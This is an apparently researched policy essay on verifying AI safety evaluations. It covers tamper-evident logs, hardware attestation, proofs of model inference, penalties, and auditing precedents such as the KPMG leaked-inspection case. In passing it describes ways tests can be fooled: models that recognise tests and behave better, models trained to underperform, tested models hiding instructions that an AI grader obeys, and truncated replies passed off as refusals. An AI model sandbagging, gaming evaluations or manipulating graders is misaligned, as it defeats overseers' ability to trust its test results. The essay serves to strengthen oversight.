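The public place can be an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't remove any without being noticed. Suppose the log has four entries, for the start and end of run 1 and the start and end of run 2. Software hashes each entry to produce a code. It then hashes the two codes from run 1 together, does the same for run 2, and combines the two results into a single code for the whole log, forming a Merkle tree. If the evaluator deletes run 2 because it went badly, the final code changes, and anyone who saved the old one can tell.

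The method also works for large logs, since proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 codes. The evaluator and the developer sign their entries with secret keys, so neither can later deny having made them. Bicakci recommends this kind of log, with timestamps from an outside authority.

A log doesn't show a run that nobody recorded. To help prevent such gaps, the developer could set its servers to refuse the evaluator's requests until the log contains a start entry. But an evaluator can still sign a log that contains invented entries, so the overseer also needs evidence from the machine that ran the test.

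### Protected hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three properties of an enclave: the hardware encrypts its memory, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded at launch.

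An overseer can check an enclave from another country in a few seconds:

1. The overseer sends the machine a random number, say 58,213.
2. The chip hashes the software that it loaded into the enclave.
3. It signs that hash and the number with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer, and returns them.
4. The overseer checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the approved test software, and that the number is 58,213.

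An imitation chip would fail the signature check, and an altered harness would have the wrong hash. An old attestation replayed to hide a change would contain the wrong number.

The attestation covers only what the chip loaded at launch, which usually doesn't include the model or the test questions. If the enclave receives them later, its software has to hash them too and include the resulting codes in a second signed statement. Otherwise the overseer would know only that the right software had run a test, not which model it tested or which questions it used, much as Mexico City knew that the machine had measured a car but not which one.

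### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete procedure for testing a model this way without showing the developer the test questions or giving the evaluator a copy of the model.

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test software and the questions.
2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first sends it to an enclave that makes a compressed copy. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the copy.
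3. A new enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a further sealed area that stops faulty or malicious code from interfering with the measurements.
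6. The enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
7. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

The signature in step 6 makes the score credible only if it covers the score itself. According to the paper's main text, the attestation binds the model and the test to the result. But in the pseudocode for this step, the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately. This is probably a mistake, since the pseudocode for step 7 includes the score. A programmer who copied the step 6 pseudocode literally would produce a valid certificate that could accompany any score.

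The protocol also prevents anyone from regrading the replies or searching the transcripts, because only one overall result leaves the enclave, which then shuts down without storing anything. This protects the questions and the model, but an overseer would want a version that also releases the transcripts in encrypted form, to be opened if there is a dispute.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on it. They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages from real users to a chatbot, a few of which try to get around its safeguards). They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on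 a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

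The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary 4-core machine, mainly because Amazon's enclaves need a larger machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. According to Schnabl and colleagues' own table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They put the figure at 21.7, but that is the ratio for the 4-core machine without an enclave.

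This is affordable for a small test. If the chatbot's 200 replies average 500 tokens each, they would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. The agent test, with 200 million tokens, would cost $11,600, which a developer could easily pay, but it would take more than three years on one such machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

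The compression is a more serious problem for safety tests. The signed statement from step 2 proves that the small copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The full model answered more MMLU questions correctly, although it also had more room for text, which may explain part of the gap. A copy that has lost some ability is more likely than the model on sale to pass a test for dangerous abilities.

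Larger enclaves would remove the need for compression. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together, which ruled out the biggest models. The 2026 benchmarking study describes NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which encrypt the connections between GPUs as well as the link to the main processor.

### How far to trust the chip

An attestation is only as reliable as the company that made the hardware. Amazon designed the enclaves in the prototype and runs the cloud that hosts them. It also develops AI models, so its hardware would be an awkward choice for testing those models.

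Enclaves have had security flaws, some of which leak information about protected work indirectly, such as through timing. Others let an attacker who controls the rest of the machine interfere with the enclave or make it read the wrong data from its memory. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, and because an attestation identifies the machine's basic software, an overseer can reject results from a version with a known flaw.

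These attacks are especially worrying if the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has physical access and a reason to want a pass. A machine at an unrelated cloud company is safer. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. Anyone forging the result would then have to break the security of every type of hardware used, but the model and the questions would be in more places, and one broken enclave could leak them.

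Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a case that wipes its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. Such chips would need years of development and make most sense for treaties between rival states. Current enclaves are probably good enough against an evaluator who wants to skip some work, since that evaluator is a much weaker opponent than a government.

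### What the cloud companies offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, using their documentation from May 2026. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but neither offers them as part of its usual service for AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no protected way of running their models. Ansari expects a model service with this protection to be feasible within two or three years and blames the delay on the companies' product decisions, since the technology exists.

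The survey left out Microsoft, which may be further ahead. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes its list of approved versions of the model, software and hidden instructions.

Ansari also found that Amazon, OpenAI and Google all had services for evaluating models, and that none of them signed the results. A customer could pass on a report from one of these services, but the recipient would have to take the customer's word that it was complete.

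An evaluator and a developer could rent a protected machine and set up the test themselves, without waiting for a finished product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about this than Ansari is about protected services. It lists proving that a safety evaluation ran and gave a certain result as a possible use of enclaves, but concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators could rely on them.

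### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can work without trusted hardware. The developer publishes a code, similar to a hash, that commits it to one specific model. For each reply, it produces a file proving that this model gave this reply to this request. The overseer can check the file without having the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, the file also reveals nothing about the model's parameters.

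Checking can take far less work than running the model. Most of the work of running it is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a multiplication can be checked in a simple way without repeating it. Suppose table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that multiplying A by B gives table C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

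The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies B by them. B's first row gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and the second gives 38. Multiplying A by 28 and 38 gives 104 and 236. Multiplying C by 2 and 3 should give the same pair but gives 104 and 239, so C is wrong. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. The checker must choose the numbers after seeing C, or a cheat could pick errors that cancel out. Proofs for language models use much more elaborate checks, but many rely on the same kind of random test.

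Producing the proof takes the most computation. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci considered it too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, and in September Ansari put it in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years. Two systems published in November have made those judgements out of date on model size. One is Sable, which Solberg tested on models with about 30 billion parameters (*Sable*, 2026). The other is FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table compares both with zkLLM, a system from 2024. The measurements for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for the other two come from Solberg.

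| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion |
| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the model's parameters | Yes | No | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware and with different lengths of text, so the times are only roughly comparable.

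That would be a heavy burden if it applied to every customer reply, but it is modest for a safety test. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for the chatbot's 200 replies would cost about $13 and take five hours on one GPU. Agent tests are harder to prove because each attempt in the example test is 40,000 tokens long, and the longest text Solberg measured is 16,384 tokens. The overseer could still ask for proofs of a random sample of replies, as it would when checking transcripts against the developer's logs.

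Unlike the developer's logs, these proofs remain valid even if the developer and the evaluator are colluding, because neither of them can produce a valid proof that the committed model refused a request when it didn't. The overseer still has to establish that the committed model is the one being sold.

In a safety test, it matters exactly what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as complete. If the chatbot first warns that hacking is illegal and then explains how to do it, an evaluator could cut the reply after the warning and have a valid proof of what looks like a refusal. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It doesn't hide the model's parameters, so it suits open models,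 or auditors whom the developer trusts with them.

Sable and FlashProve also prove the calculations of a modified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds fractions differently from run to run. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5, the modified version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Modified versions of Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. The two versions could still differ on whether to refuse a borderline request, so a developer that wants the proof to apply to its product would have to sell the modified version.

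*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation as it actually ran, allowing for rounding. This would let developers keep their usual software, but so far it has mostly been tested on much smaller models. A sampled proof also gives weaker assurance than a complete one, because it can miss errors outside the sample.

### Checking a service by its replies

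An overseer without attestations or proofs can still compare a service's replies with what the claimed model would write. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a trusted copy of the claimed model gives a particular token a 5% chance at each of 1,000 points. The claimed model should choose that token about 50 times, and the count would seldom differ from that by more than 14. If the service chose it 120 times, it is almost certainly running something else.

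A dishonest service can make the switch harder to detect by sending only some requests to the other model. If it diverted a tenth of them, the expected count would rise from 50 to 57, a difference that chance could easily produce. The overseer would need about 9,000 such points for a reasonably clear result, which is feasible because a few hundred long replies contain many more tokens than that.

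*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats partial substitution as the case a good test must handle. It also recommends sending requests that look like ordinary traffic.

An honest service may also differ from the trusted copy, for instance because it uses different chips or picks tokens slightly more randomly. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for such differences before it looks for unusual replies. It kept false alarms within its chosen limit for all 26 honest services it checked, and it needed only a few hundred requests, costing cents, to detect substitution in 10% of replies.

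These methods need a copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can get a copy of an open model, but only the developer has copies of a closed one. An overseer could ask the developer to run the comparison in an enclave. The overseer could also compare the replies from the safety test with those an ordinary customer gets later. This wouldn't identify the model that customers get, but it could show that their model behaves differently from the one that passed.

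### What a valid proof leaves open

If an overseer had hashes in advance, a complete log, and an attestation or proof for every reply, the effect would depend on what caused the false pass.

| Cause of the false pass | Would the proof stop it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Yes, for tests of a model | A flaw in the hardware or the proof system |
| Substitution | Yes, if the hashes cover hidden instructions and filters too | Customers may get a different version |
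| Selective reporting | Only if the log includes every run | The developer lends the evaluator a copy to practise on outside the log |
| Honest error | Sometimes; it prevents mix-ups of versions and results | A bug counts blank replies as refusals |
| Lax evaluation | No | The requests are easy or the grader is lenient |
| Deception by the tested party | Partly; the developer can't secretly swap the model | The model recognises the test and behaves better |

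An evaluator that sends 200 blunt requests gets as valid a proof as one that spends weeks disguising its requests. Bicakci, writing about research proposals, says attestation shows that the approved model and rules produced the score, but applying a flawed rule consistently doesn't fix it. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that the science of safety evaluation is at an early stage and that secure hardware can't determine which tests to run.

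A valid proof also doesn't show that the evaluator tried hard enough. If the evaluator gives an agent ten minutes for a task that needs two hours, the proof will accurately record that the agent failed. But an overseer who opens the committed file can see the time limit, which makes lax testing easier to find. Enclaves could also help honest evaluators test more thoroughly, because software running inside an enclave could examine the model's internal parameters without anyone taking a copy.

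Extra effort may not help against a model that deliberately does badly. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer has trained a model to underperform on them. They think secure chips might be able to show that no such training took place, but this would require checking the training as well as the test.

A proof can also cover the grader if the grader is software and runs in the enclave. The overseer would then know which grader produced the verdicts, but would still have to measure how many harmful replies it misses. An AI grader may also follow instructions hidden in the text it grades. Bicakci expects some applicants to hide such instructions in research proposals and would record suspicious passages for the auditor. A tested model could do the same in its replies, and the proof would still be valid if the grader obeyed.

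The last step of the Attestable Audits protocol connects the tested model with the one on sale, but it requires every customer's request to go through an enclave, which the services in Ansari's survey did not offer. It also requires an exact match. If the hash covers the hidden instructions, changing one line of them changes the hash, and the developer then has to repeat the test or persuade the overseer that the change is harmless. Developers make such changes often, so an overseer would probably allow small ones. It would then have to decide what counts as small, and could use the comparison of replies to check whether a change had altered the model's behaviour.

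These techniques mostly can't verify the audits of company practices that Illinois will require, because a chip can't sign an interview or a judgement about a policy the way it signs a calculation. Hashes would still be useful for documents. If a developer had to log a hash of its safety committee's minutes within a day of each meeting, it couldn't write a year's worth of minutes just before the auditor arrived, though it could still invent minutes for a meeting that never took place and log them on time.

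## Penalties, and checks on the overseer

An evaluator that expects to be caught occasionally may still cheat if the penalty is small. The four techniques therefore need to be combined with a substantial penalty and an overseer willing to impose it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an evaluator saves $200,000 by skipping tests and inventing the results, and its overseer would find out 5% of the time. A penalty of F dollars then costs a cheat 0.05 × F on average. Cheating stops paying only when that is more than $200,000, so F has to be above $4 million. If g is the gain from cheating and p is the chance of detection, the condition is

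pF > g

An overseer would detect 5% of fakes if it back-checked one job in ten and exposed half of the fakes among them. If it back-checked a fifth of all jobs, as in Gujarat, and exposed 90% of the fakes among them, the detection rate p would be 18% and a penalty of just over $1.1 million would be enough.

Raising the chance of detection, p, is often more practical than raising the fine, F. An evaluator with $1 million in the bank can't pay $4 million, so a $4 million fine deters it no more than a $1 million fine. To deter it with fines alone, the overseer would need to catch more than 20% of fakes.

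Mistakes by the overseer also increase the necessary penalty. If it wrongly punishes honest evaluators 1% of the time, dishonesty raises the chance of punishment by only 4 percentage points, from 1% to 5%. The penalty then has to exceed $200,000 / 0.04, or $5 million, and honest evaluators will start to wonder whether the work is worth the risk.

A single flat fine also favours evaluators that cheat a lot. An evaluator that fakes ten jobs gains $2 million and has about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. A fine of $4.5 million would deter it from faking one job but not from faking all ten, because the expected fine for ten would be only $1.8 million. The overseer can fix this by rechecking an evaluator's earlier jobs once it catches a fake, and fining it for each one it finds, if the records still exist.

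The formula treats an evaluator as one calculating person. But the employee who skips the tests may be short of time and will never pay the company's fine. Banning individual employees from the work affects them more directly, although the vehicle studies suggest that a lenient employer would pass its habits on to their replacements.

### What cheating stations lose in California

California punishes smog-check fraud mostly by taking away licences. The Bureau of Automotive Repair publishes the results of the cases it built from test data alone and filed with the state's Attorney General. It does not include cases that began with undercover cars or surveillance.

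| Year | Cases filed | Licences revoked | Suspended | Put on probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 555 | 39 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 63 | 342 | 30 | 48 |
| 2021 | 99 | 124 | 36 | 47 |
| 2023 | 91 | 62 | 12 | 17 |
| 2025 | 115 | 92 | 3 | 11 |
| All years, 2016–2025 | 1,534 | 1,356 | 139 | 258 |

Cases can take more than a year, so the revocations in one row often result from filings in an earlier row. Outcomes also outnumber filings, presumably because one filing can cover both a station and its technicians. More than three quarters of the outcomes were revocations, which are about the most severe form of administrative discipline.

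The chance of losing a licence is harder to work out. Even if all 92 revocations in 2025 were of stations, that would be only about 1% of the state's roughly 8,000. If one station in ten cheats, a cheating station's risk would be about 11% a year, but nobody knows the real share. The bureau warns that the fall in filings since 2017 does not necessarily show a fall in fraud, because fewer stations, complicated cases and limited resources also contributed. The bureau does seem to punish the right stations, because cars certified by stations whose licences were later revoked or suspended failed roadside tests more often.

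Revocation best deters a business that expects to operate for years. A garage that opens to sell certificates for a few months has little to lose, and the same would be true of a new AI auditor set up to profit from the first compulsory audits.

### What AI evaluators stand to lose

| Who is at risk | Penalty in the AI law | Largest gain it would deter at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in Illinois, first violation | Up to $1 million | $50,000 |
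| Developer in Illinois, later violations | Up to $3 million each | $150,000 |
| Auditor in Illinois | None | Nothing |
| Registered auditor in California, from 2029 | Removal from the registry, or referral to the Attorney General | 5% of the value of its future audits under California law |
| Licensed organisation under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Loss of its federal licence | 5% of the value of its future licensed work |

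Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois fines fall only on developers and that only the Attorney General can seek them. If an auditor invented an entire audit, its client might be fined for not having had one. The client could then sue the auditor for breach of contract, but is unlikely to do so if it wanted the false pass.

The fines are small even for developers. They apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt these companies more.

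Losing its licence would be serious for an AI evaluator, but the overseer may hesitate to revoke it if few others can do the work. When California closes a garage, drivers can find another one nearby. But if only three organisations can competently test a model for help with biological weapons, closing one leaves developers with two, and both may be busy. An evaluator that knows this has less reason to fear losing its licence. Overseers could reduce the problem by suspending a single department, banning the people responsible, or making the evaluator pay a competitor to redo its recent work.

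### An inspector general checks the EPA

Penalties and detection both depend on an overseer doing its job, so somebody has to check the overseer. In vehicle inspection, states check garages, and the federal rule on covert audits requires the officials who do the checking to be audited at least once a year. The EPA oversees the states, and the EPA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, reviews how well the EPA does this.

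The inspector general's 2018 review covered the 23 states (counting the District of Columbia as one) that ran the stricter kind of emissions programme. Its report, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Collecting Additional Performance Data from States* (2018), describes a good deal of work that nobody had done:

- Of the 22 states that had to evaluate their programme every two years, nine had done no evaluation. Another five had relied on computer models instead of measured emissions.
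- Four of the 23 had not tested cars on the road, which is the federal equivalent of a back-check.
- The annual reports of 12 states differed from the EPA's own summary of them, in some cases by millions of vehicles.

Part of the explanation is that the regulation on evaluations referred readers to a paragraph for the minimum requirements, and that paragraph was blank except for the word "reserved". Three states said the rule or the guidance had confused them. Some states also counted a car that failed two parts of the test as one failure, while others counted it as two.

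Collecting evidence is of little use if nobody is responsible for looking at it. Colorado's roadside sensors had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen cars before the study that first alerted the EPA, but people noticed this only when they went back to the data afterwards.

Reviewing the EPA's oversight did have some effect. An earlier review found that only 11 of 34 inspection programmes sent the EPA their reports on time between 1999 and 2004. After that the EPA introduced a checklist and an annual workshop, and by 2018 every state was reporting. The EPA also accepted all seven of the 2018 recommendations.

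Every checker could need a checker of its own, but in practice the job gets smaller at each step. California has to watch thousands of garages, while the inspector general had only 23 programmes to review and could learn most of what it needed by requesting documents and noting which ones did not exist. If an overseer of AI evaluators published its yearly test counts, anyone could spot a missing figure.

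### How the US audit regulator inspects firms

Financial auditing is a closer comparison for the company audits that Illinois will require. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, because the accounting profession had been supervising itself. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that registers the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 of these companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

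PCAOB inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, some because they look risky and some at random. They read the working papers and question the staff instead of repeating the whole audit. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign the report. If the auditor didn't, that is a deficiency, even if the client's accounts later turn out to be right. The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

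All this depends on the audit papers, which auditors must keep for seven years. But in an Illinois AI audit, the developer might not let the auditor keep any, leaving an inspector with no papers to check.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB's sampling works only if firms don't know which audits it will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the list of chosen audits in advance.

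KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, with about twice as many findings in 2014 as its competitors averaged. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped lead the PCAOB's inspections of the firm. Sweet brought confidential material, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, soon joined KPMG too. A third, Jeffrey Wada, stayed at the PCAOB but hoped for a job at KPMG, and he passed Holder the inspection plans for 2016 and 2017.

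When the 2016 list arrived, several of the bank audits on it were still within the 45 days that auditors then had to put a file in order after signing a report. Senior partners had staff go through those files again and improve them before the inspectors came. The inspectors then saw papers that were better than KPMG's usual work, so the results were weak evidence about the hundreds of audits that were not on the list.

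This came to light in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had been tipped off about a coming inspection reported the tip and the firm's lawyers told the authorities. The PCAOB's inspections had not uncovered it. KPMG dismissed six people, including the head of its US audit practice, and prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB. The settlement also covered a separate scandal in which audit staff had shared answers to training exams. Some had lowered the pass mark by altering the exam software, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

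An AI overseer could guard against the same trick fairly easily by requiring evaluators to submit hashes of their complete files on the day they report, and drawing the sample only after that. An evaluator that saw a leaked list could then prepare excuses, but couldn't change the evidence without being detected. The PCAOB took a step in this direction in 2024, when it adopted a rule cutting the 45 days to 14.

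Hiring is harder to fix, because the people best qualified to inspect AI evaluators are those who have worked for one, and many will want to go back. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in both directions. The KPMG case suggests that moves between auditors and their overseer need cooling-off periods too.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, audited hundreds of mostly small public companies, as well as Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

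According to the SEC, staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates, and filed them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that had not happened and approvals that Borgers and a second reviewer had not given. At least three quarters of the filings the SEC examined had received no second review, although a firm may not issue an audit report without one.

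The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC. The ban took effect immediately, so the firm's clients needed new auditors.

The $14 million fine comes to about $9,300 for each of the 1,500 filings. Some of those filings were only quarterly reviews, but for many of the rest, a proper audit would have cost much more than $9,300. Even if detection had been certain, the fine would barely have removed the gain from cheating, so the ban was the main penalty.

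PCAOB inspectors had found serious deficiencies in the firm's audits before the SEC acted, yet it kept signing reports. An inspection finding does not stop a firm from working, and somebody still has to bring a case. An overseer of AI evaluators should therefore decide in advance how many bad findings trigger a wider search of the evaluator's files. Even a crude search would have helped a lot here, because the firm reused one year's working papers for the next and changed only the dates, much as a dishonest emissions tester uses a clean donor car to pass other cars.

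### The PCAOB since 2025

The SEC appoints and removes the PCAOB's board members and approves its standards and budget, as Ho explains in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. In July 2025 the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), some politicians have criticised the appointments that followed as inconsistent with the board's mission to protect investors.

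The SEC set the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362 million, 9.4% less than the 2025 budget, and cut the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reports. Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*, a law firm's briefing, puts the budget only 4% below what the PCAOB spent in 2025, with cuts of $6 million to inspections and $4 million to enforcement. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of one of the four largest accounting firms.

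Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to choose which clients and accounts to examine most closely. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) quotes him calling this his first priority and reports that it could lead to more inspections of individual audits. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, describes the plans as a revamp of the whole programme. Using internal assessments is a sensible way to find honest mistakes. But a firm like BF Borgers would be unlikely to direct inspectors to papers it had invented, so inspectors would still need to choose a good share of audits at random.

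In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

Better inspection results for the six largest firms came out the same month (Cohn, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, 2026). The improvement could reflect better audits or gentler inspectors, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The KPMG case showed that results can also improve because a firm has seen the list of audits to be inspected.

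This shows how quickly a new government can change an overseer when one body controls its board, standards and money, though it doesn't prove that audits have got worse. An AI overseer would be safer with members on long, overlapping terms and a budget fixed for several years. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and the same charge could pay for checks on auditors if the legislature ordered them.

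### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar body for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors". It would be a non-profit whose standards would need final approval from the government, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Because it would be outside the civil service, it should be able to change its methods as fast as the industry does.

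They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit offers | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on what the developer says | Yes, this is the best of current practice and the suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the developer's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
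| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems, practices and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet |

The levels would stop a developer from presenting a week of chatbot testing as a full investigation. But they grade how well an audit guards against a dishonest developer, not a dishonest auditor. An auditor who invents results could also falsely claim AAL-2 instead of AAL-1. The oversight body would have to check that the auditor had the access the level requires, for example by asking the developer which confidential files the auditor opened and which staff it interviewed.

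The plan is attractive because the overseer can be small. It needs only enough experts to re-examine a sample of the work, since others do the original tests. The main objection is that developers still choose the auditors and in most cases pay them, which gives auditors the same incentive to be lenient that garages had. Gujarat's back-checks worked alongside random assignment of auditors and central payment, and nobody knows how well inspections alone would work.

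### Whether governments should run the tests

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, argues that the government should be directly involved in testing the most dangerous AI systems. It compares nine auditing systems in fields including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could hurt outsiders, where claims were expensive to verify, where the information was sensitive, and where a few companies dominated. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence and help to collect it.

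Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to the model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that only involve sending requests to the model.

The evidence is weaker than the study's coverage of nine industries may suggest, because the study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure whether the auditing works. It assumes that arrangements that fit an industry's conditions are effective, though some may just be old habits.

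The better argument is that a public tester has no clients to lose by being strict. In New York, the stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals opened nearby, and competition should likewise not affect an AI tester with a fixed public budget.

The biggest obstacle is finding enough experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to evaluate AI systems itself. Roughly that many people worldwide now evaluate the most advanced models full-time, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. A body that only audits the evaluators would compete for the same people but need fewer of them.

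Private auditors and government evaluators can both be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of those they oversee. A private auditor wants next year's contract. A government may want its own country's AI companies to win, or may be a large customer of the model it is testing. Having a public body supervise private auditors doesn't avoid the problem, because the PCAOB's recent history shows that such a body is also exposed to politics.

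One advantage of public testers is that their staff can hold security clearances, which helps when a test involves weapons or undisclosed software flaws. But secrecy also protects careless testers. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports, and any auditors' working papers that reach the state, from its freedom of information law, so only officials could discover that the papers were inadequate. Public testers also make mistakes, as when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the hacking test that ended up affecting real people. An outside body, perhaps another country's institute, would need to back-check a government tester's work.

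The two proposals conflict less than they appear to. Stein and colleagues leave company audits to private firms under public oversight, which an auditor of auditors could provide. The case for public testing is stronger when the tests cover hacking or biological weapons, because a false pass could be disastrous and few private firms have the skills to run them.

### Whistleblowers

A partner exposed KPMG, and an anonymous email about leaked files started the Delve affair. An overseer's sample did not find the problem in either case.

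Insiders can report fraud without sampling an evaluator's results, because they already know about it. Suppose five employees know that their evaluator invented a set of results, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. At that chance of detection, a penalty of about $490,000 would be enough to deter the $200,000 fraud, which needed a $4 million penalty when the chance of detection was 5%.

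This is optimistic, since people who fear the same boss tend to stay quiet together. The number of insiders may also be falling. If an evaluator has AI agents run its tests and write its reports, only one or two people might know that something is wrong.

California's law is the more helpful of the two here. AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, bars registered auditors from using employment contracts to stop staff from going to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the state's misconduct channel. It also requires the state to keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, so a second complaint can be read alongside the first.

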